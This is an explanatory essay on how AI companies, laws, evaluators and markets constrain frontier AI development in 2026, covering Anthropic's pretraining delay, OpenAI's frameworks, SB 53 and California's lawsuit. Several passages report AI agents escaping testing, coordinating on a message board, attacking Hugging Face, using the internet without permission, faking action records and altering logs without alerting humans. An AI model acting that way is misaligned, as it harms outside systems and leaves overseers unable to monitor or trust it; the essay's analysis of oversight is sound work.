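On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026; quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). It applied to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could then provide, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal.

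Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. He does not say who made the decision, only that "we" did. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is prepared to extend the delay if Anthropic has not made enough progress by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

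*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after it announced the delay. Investors may have liked the caution or thought the delay too short to matter. They may also have been reacting to rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption.

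Outsiders cannot easily check how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. In that case, it would have given up little by delaying. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. The transfer of staff is stronger evidence of a sacrifice, because those people would otherwise have been building models.

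### Why six weeks might gain only days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Anthropic recovers most of the time lost to the six-week delay, mainly because its research continues. During those weeks, its staff can find better ways to train a model. They can then use these methods when pretraining begins in January, so the new model learns faster.

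When one company delays a model, its rivals keep working. Suppose company A would release a powerful model on 1 March, and company B would release an equally powerful one on 15 March. If A delays by six weeks, to 12 April, it goes from two weeks ahead of B to four weeks behind, which could cost it billions of dollars in sales. But the world gets a model that powerful only two weeks later, on 15 March. If B had been ahead from the start, A's delay would not have changed when the world got one.

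The 14-day wait could matter more than the six-week delay, even though it is shorter. For two weeks after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. Lifland's group estimates that if Anthropic kept to this wait throughout a period of rapid automation, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later.

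The wait has more effect than the delay to pretraining because it happens with every frontier model rather than once. But a company does not lose all the time it waits, because its researchers carry on with the best AI they already have, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

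The estimates come from a model with many uncertain assumptions, so the exact number of days deserves little confidence. The argument behind them is more reliable. A company that delays one stage of its work while continuing the rest will lose less time than the delay lasts.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50. He revises the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step, and proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

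Postponing dangerous AI was also only one of Anthropic's aims. The extra weeks are worth having if they stop a thief from copying its next model or make that model less likely to deceive people, even if the rest of the industry does not slow down at all.

Amodei hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices. When recruits join because of a particular practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. If rivals adopted the 14-day wait for this reason, it would affect the whole field. So far this is mostly a hope, though Lifland agrees that the wait is useful as practice.

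### Policies that became looser

OpenAI's April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework lets it lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would increase the danger to the public whatever OpenAI did, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm.

The company set conditions for lowering its requirements. It has to confirm that the rival's release has happened, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

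That last condition allows a large drop in protection. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards block 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It could argue that anyone it refused would use the rival's model, but that argument would fail if OpenAI's model were more capable or had far more users. If every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could lead all the others to lower their standards.

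OpenAI did not use the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra. It applied the stricter requirements and waited.

Anthropic's change went further because it weakened the company's original commitment, which PC Gamer quotes, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outpaced its safety procedures.

The company justified the change by arguing that if a careful developer paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promised to delay development, but only if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant.

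The argument has some merit. As the example of companies A and B shows, a pause by one company may change little and put that company at a serious disadvantage. But the argument also suits any company that would like to keep going. Whether Anthropic is in the lead is a matter of judgement, and its executives make that judgement while competing with the companies they compare it to.

Nine months after weakening its promise, Anthropic delayed pretraining anyway. A company can therefore be careful without a binding rule, but staff and outsiders no longer know in advance what would make it stop. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

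Changes in staff can weaken a policy without altering its text. OpenAI has reportedly broken up its Preparedness team, which carried out the framework's tests for dangerous capabilities. Reorganising such a team might put its testers closer to the people who build the models and so help them find problems sooner, but it might also leave nobody whose main job is to insist on the tests. By August 2026, OpenAI had also lost several senior people in safety and ethics, including Johannes Heidecke, who had defended its shorter tests the year before.

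OpenAI is also revising the framework that required it to slow down. It says it needs a broader approach that covers training as well as release, which would fix a weakness. But until it publishes the new rules, outsiders can't tell whether the new rules would have required the August pause.

### Growing maturity or a passing scare

The decisions of 2026 have two plausible explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic may be maturing quickly, building in months the kind of checks that took older industries decades. Or their leaders may have chosen to wait after a frightening summer, and could choose differently next time.

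The order of events supports the idea that the companies are maturing. OpenAI paused in August after an accident, then cancelled a model in September because of test results. In November, Anthropic delayed a model it had not begun to train, and Amodei said there had been no incident. Each decision came at an earlier stage than the one before, but two companies over four months are weak evidence of a trend.

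OpenAI has also added a standing check that would have been useful before July. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation" that the model must pass before staff use it inside the company. This is better evidence of maturity than a pause because it applies to every model deployed internally, even when no one is alarmed.

Other evidence suggests the scare mattered more. Fortune (2026) quotes Roon, a popular commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, who welcomed the summer's pauses but added, "Next time let’s do it proactively". No new incident preceded Anthropic's November delay, but the company was under pressure. Nolan reports that prominent safety researchers had broken with the company and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just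 declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

Employees may have been one of the strongest checks, although no framework mentions them as one. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. It warns that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune reported that some people in the industry thought the letter led directly to the pauses. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused.

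Employees' threats to resign can work quickly, since a developer cannot easily replace its best researchers. But this pressure depends on staff staying worried and knowing about problems such as failed tests.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders cannot see. This makes any single decision hard to interpret, because a company that had to wait would probably issue the same announcement as one that chose to.

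On balance, the pauses look more like decisions made after a scare than a result of maturity. Only OpenAI's August pause clearly followed from a written commitment, and the company is now rewriting the document containing it. The new monitoring and the required check before internal use are more promising, but they are only a few months old and OpenAI can change them at any time.

The known delays also lasted only weeks, and each company had other models to sell in the meantime. A serious danger might require a longer and more expensive delay. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, argued that a pause should give a company "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than have a fixed length. Freedman expects the length to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify that their own models are aligned.

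Anthropic will have to decide in January whether to start on schedule or delay further. Starting on schedule will show little about how firm its standards are if its safety work has gone well. But if that work has gone badly and OpenAI has just released a stronger model, a further delay would be the best evidence yet that a young company's own checks can hold when waiting means falling behind.

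## Whether laws, outside evaluators and shareholders can supply the missing checks

OpenAI and Anthropic can't rewrite a law the way they can rewrite their own policies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, or SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety.

It is a modest law. The governor had vetoed a broader bill in 2024, and a California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency. Its heaviest duties fall on AI developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. According to Fortune (2026) and the law firm O’Melveny, such a company must:

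- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and how it protects its models from theft
- publish a report on each new frontier model, with a summary of its risk assessment
- regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company
- tell the state within 15 days if it loses control of a model and this causes injury or damage, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

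Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) adds that a large developer must both draft and implement its risk protocols. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

None of this lets California stop a release. If a company's framework promises to hold back any model that is too risky, breaking that promise is illegal, but the company decides how much risk is too much, and the state can act only afterwards. The duty to report incidents also generally begins when somebody suffers harm, so it probably would not have covered the agents that an OpenAI team saw in May 2026 leaving each other notes and using the internet without permission.

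The European Union has more power. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show they comply. Companies that sign the code agree to write a safety framework, decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead with it, and report on the model to the European Commission. Meta declined to sign in 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

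Under the Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses. The Commission can therefore stop a model, but would normally do so after launch. This power might not cover a research model that never goes on sale, like the main one in OpenAI's July incident.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to meet both sets of rules. As well as promising not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI commits itself to:

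- reassess the framework at least once a year
- present important changes to the safety committee of its nonprofit's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary
- publish those changes, with reasons, within 30 days
- update its report on a model covered by the European rules if something, such as a serious incident, undermines the case for the model's safety.

These commitments make it harder to weaken a rule quietly, but the two boards receive the changes "for oversight", and the framework does not require either board to approve them.

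OpenAI's stricter promises, including the one that led to the August pause, are in its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) calls that framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices that go beyond the law. But the company has named the newer document as its framework under SB 53, so California may find it harder to use SB 53 to enforce the older one.

A law that fines companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason to promise less, and the commitments in OpenAI's newer framework are hedged. OpenAI will estimate risks using its three tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and most of its tiers for loss of control are "exploratory".

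### The Midas Project's allegation

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. The law requires companies to follow the rules they set for themselves. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune, "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are."

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the allegation covers the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The framework describes tiers of risk, but OpenAI did not publish a tier for any of the three. It did rate the models under its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra Critical for hacking. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, a danger the July incident had just illustrated.

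OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said its approach was still based on the Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

The allegation is strongest on loss of control, for which the framework defines three tiers, and weakest on harmful manipulation, because OpenAI has not defined any tiers for it. Even on loss of control, the framework contains no express promise to publish a tier for every model, and the company's lawyers could cite the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" in its defense.

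OpenAI published evidence about loss of control in its safety overview for Astra, including how often the model took destructive or unauthorised actions in tests. OpenAI also acknowledges there that it is still investigating a trend that could make its models harder to monitor. But a reader can't tell from these results whether the company thinks Astra has reached the second tier, where a model can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. If OpenAI used the results to assign Astra a tier, outsiders could hold the company to that judgement.

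The Midas Project had made a similar allegation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that its Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked the second. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report it released with the model. OpenAI therefore settled the meaning of its own rule in the same document it used to justify the release, though it may have been right about what it originally meant.

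Losing the case would cost OpenAI little. Three violations would mean fines of at most $3 million, which even the smallest company with these duties earns in about two days.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Its title page lists laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so the case may never resolve the Midas Project's allegation.

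The older laws may reach further. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies, including the continuous monitoring called for in the Preparedness Framework, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If a court agrees that this misled the public, OpenAI could be liable for breaking promises in a document it wrote voluntarily.

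According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The company allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

OpenAI says it takes the problem seriously and will keep working with Bonta's office. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) also quotes a spokesman who said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. The objection is partly fair, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also entered real systems, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI's own monitoring fell short of what it had promised.

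The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents once, but it could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom OpenAI misled. The state's request for a court order matters more, because a judge could forbid OpenAI to run certain tests, which nobody can do under SB 53. But the suit came four months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and the state still has to prove its case.

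### Investigators who saw part of the evidence

Outside evaluators can start sooner than a court, because a company can invite them in. After the July incident, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, examine some of its records.

The public learned a good deal from the reports that followed, and Congressman Greg Casar (2026) lists some of the findings in a letter to Altman. About 1,200 agents had coordinated through the message board, and some 700 took part in the attack. Agents faked records of their actions and tried to alter logs, and none alerted a human. Casar writes that OpenAI's first disclosures had suggested a much smaller incident.

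Casar also objects to the terms of the investigation. The investigators had six days of supervised access, and they could not see everything the models had written. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' use of message boards in May. They also warned that their analysis, which relied partly on AI, might contain errors.

In a letter a week later, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had provided data on only one week. The two letters therefore don't make clear whether the investigators saw 7 days of activity or 18.

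Either period may be long enough to learn how the agents broke into Hugging Face, but both are too short to learn why OpenAI missed the warnings, because the first warning came on 26 May. OpenAI set the restrictions on access. A company can have good reasons for such restrictions, since its logs may contain private data or reveal unfixed flaws, but a company with something to hide would want the same ones.

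Both politicians asked OpenAI for more information. Casar asked how it had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the tests began. Blumenthal asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches, and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations. Answers to Blumenthal's questions would help show how well the committee works in practice, since it helped earn OpenAI a score of 90% for board oversight. But OpenAI doesn't have to answer a letter from one member of Congress, and Casar complained that its reply to an earlier letter had left key questions unanswered. Blumenthal has proposed a law that would require independent audits.

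### METR's verdict on Anthropic

On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of an Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had claimed in the report that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that people did not intend. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or how it had trained its models to behave.

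That makes the agreement less reassuring. If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, the next model may not be safe, even if the company is just as careful. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one existed.

The review also shows why access to unpublished material matters. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

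METR could publish its criticism, but it could not delay a model. In September, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, welcome this but think it falls short of bank supervision, which Anthropic had cited as a model. They name three things that a bank supervisor has and an embedded evaluator lacks:

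- The bank does not pay the supervisor, so it can't stop paying when it dislikes a finding.
- The supervisor has a known series of steps, from a question to a warning to an order.
- The supervisor can act, for example by freezing a product.

One proposal is for AI developers to pay into a common fund, which an independent body would use to employ supervisors inside each company. A contract would let the supervisors block a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. The contract could take effect without a new law.

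Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company could withdraw from such a contract just when a stop would cost it most, so they think a law would eventually have to replace it. But legal powers help only if someone uses them. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### The researchers OpenAI fired

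Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to an Associated Press report.

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, METR's technical contact, said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In their letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

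Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules were at the time. A company is entitled to punish staff who leak secrets, and a good motive does not make a leak harmless. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could make evaluators' work harder, because an engineer unsure what counts as sensitive will find it safer to tell METR less.

SB 53 protects AI developers' employees who report serious dangers, but only if they report to certain people, such as the attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. A private evaluator such as METR does not appear to be among them. An employee could therefore have more protection when complaining to the state than when answering a question from an evaluator the company invited in.

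### What a stock-market listing adds

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in the largest initial public offering on record. A listed company is subject to checks that it did not design and cannot drop, though these were designed to protect investors' money.

American listed companies must assess their controls over financial reporting, and the larger ones need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. A newly listed company has until its second annual report to comply. The auditors check whether the company's accounts are reliable, not whether it tested a model properly before release. The New York Stock Exchange requires an internal audit department, which could check model testing, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not require one.

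Liability may be a stronger check. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle charges that it had misled investors about the plane's safety. A Delaware court had also allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. That case settled for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing itself rather than to the victims' families. Directors of an AI company therefore have a reason to ask how it controls its most serious danger, and to keep a record of the answer.

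Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue if the directors fail to do this. They need at least 2% of the shares if the company is unlisted, but $2 million worth is enough if it is listed. In a company valued at $1.75 trillion, 2% would be worth $35 billion, so the listing has given many more people the right to sue. But only shareholders can sue, and some of them may think the directors care too much about safety.

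Anthropic also had to publish a prospectus, which disclosed more about the Long-Term Benefit Trust but not the terms of the Trust's power to block decisions.

The listing could also make delays harder. Investors paid a price that assumes fast growth, and employees who own shares lose money if the share price falls. Anthropic has also committed to buying computing power, and Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate of up to $517 billion for the agreements it made in the eleven months to August 2026. Spread over ten years, that would be about $1 billion a week, which the company has to pay whether or not its next model is ready.

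Shareholders can't easily vote out the founders, who hold just over half the votes on most matters. A falling share price could still pressure the founders by making it harder to recruit staff and raise money. There is only one case to judge by so far. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic delayed pretraining and its shares rose, but the delay did not take any product off sale.

### Whether customers will reward careful developers

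Rosenbacke and colleagues think the market could favour careful companies. Developers earn money when customers use AI for decisions such as approving a loan or making a diagnosis. Hospitals and banks have to defend those decisions to patients and regulators. If they can't show who checked an AI system and who could have stopped it, they will adopt it slowly. A developer that can show this is easier to buy from, so it sells more, and its rivals have to follow.

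An adequate answer, in their view, names a person, gives a date and a number, and describes a power to stop that someone has used or tested. If nobody has, the company should admit that. Publishing such answers would expose some of the gaps in existing frameworks. It would also be a small burden, because a company would not have to slow down to do it.

They say all this depends on customers, insurers and investors asking the questions and acting on the answers. Otherwise, the first company to improve its governance pays for it and gets nothing in return, and only a law can make the others do the same.

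Customers may ask about the dangers that affect them and ignore the rest. Suppose a hospital can buy a model for $10 million from a careful developer or a similar one for $9 million from a careless one. If the extra care prevents $2 million of the hospital's expected losses from wrong diagnoses, the hospital saves $1 million overall by buying the more expensive model. But if it prevents $2 million of damage to other companies' computers, the hospital gains nothing and buys the cheaper model. OpenAI's customers had good reason to want an agent that was honest about its work, but less reason to care whether the company's tests endangered Hugging Face.

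Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the same large investment funds own shares in nearly every large company, so a fund could lose money if one of its companies damaged another. Unlike a single customer, a fund therefore has a reason to ask about external harm, though harm to people who own no shares would still not appear in its accounts.

The paper has no evidence that buyers have behaved this way. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, and they would presumably benefit if buyers began to demand such reviews.

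### Rules that burden newcomers or go out of date

A law could require checks before customers care about them, but it could also protect established companies from new competitors. If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 0.04% for one with $50 billion. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that large laboratories can absorb such costs most easily, and that shared services for smaller ones would narrow the gap but not close it.

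The leading developers have supported regulation. In June OpenAI proposed a federal law based partly on those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. In August OpenAI argued for rules that go beyond reporting. Barmann notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive bill that Congress has not passed. The companies may sincerely want better safety, but they can also afford to comply with rules that would strain a newcomer.

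SB 53 deals with this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties. That helps newcomers, but Shavell's theory predicts that companies with few assets will take the least care. If a small company trains a dangerous model, it has lighter duties under the law even though the threat of damages is also weakest. A threshold based on what a model can do would target the risk better, but it would be harder to enforce because someone would have to test the model first.

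Rules can also become outdated. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, which indicated high capability when the legislature chose that threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. If the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations in 2025 could be matched in 2027 with about 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and the law would not cover the newer model. O'Melveny notes that SB 53 directs state agencies to help keep its requirements current, but amending a statute takes longer than training a model.

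California avoided part of this problem by letting each developer write its own framework. OpenAI can add a new danger to its list in a month, without waiting for the legislature. The drawback is disputes like the one the Midas Project started, over what a company meant by rules it wrote and interprets itself.

Legislators could instead write stricter rules that expire after a few years unless renewed. This would remove useless requirements, but it could also remove useful ones, because a rule that has prevented a disaster may leave no evidence that it worked when legislators vote on renewal.
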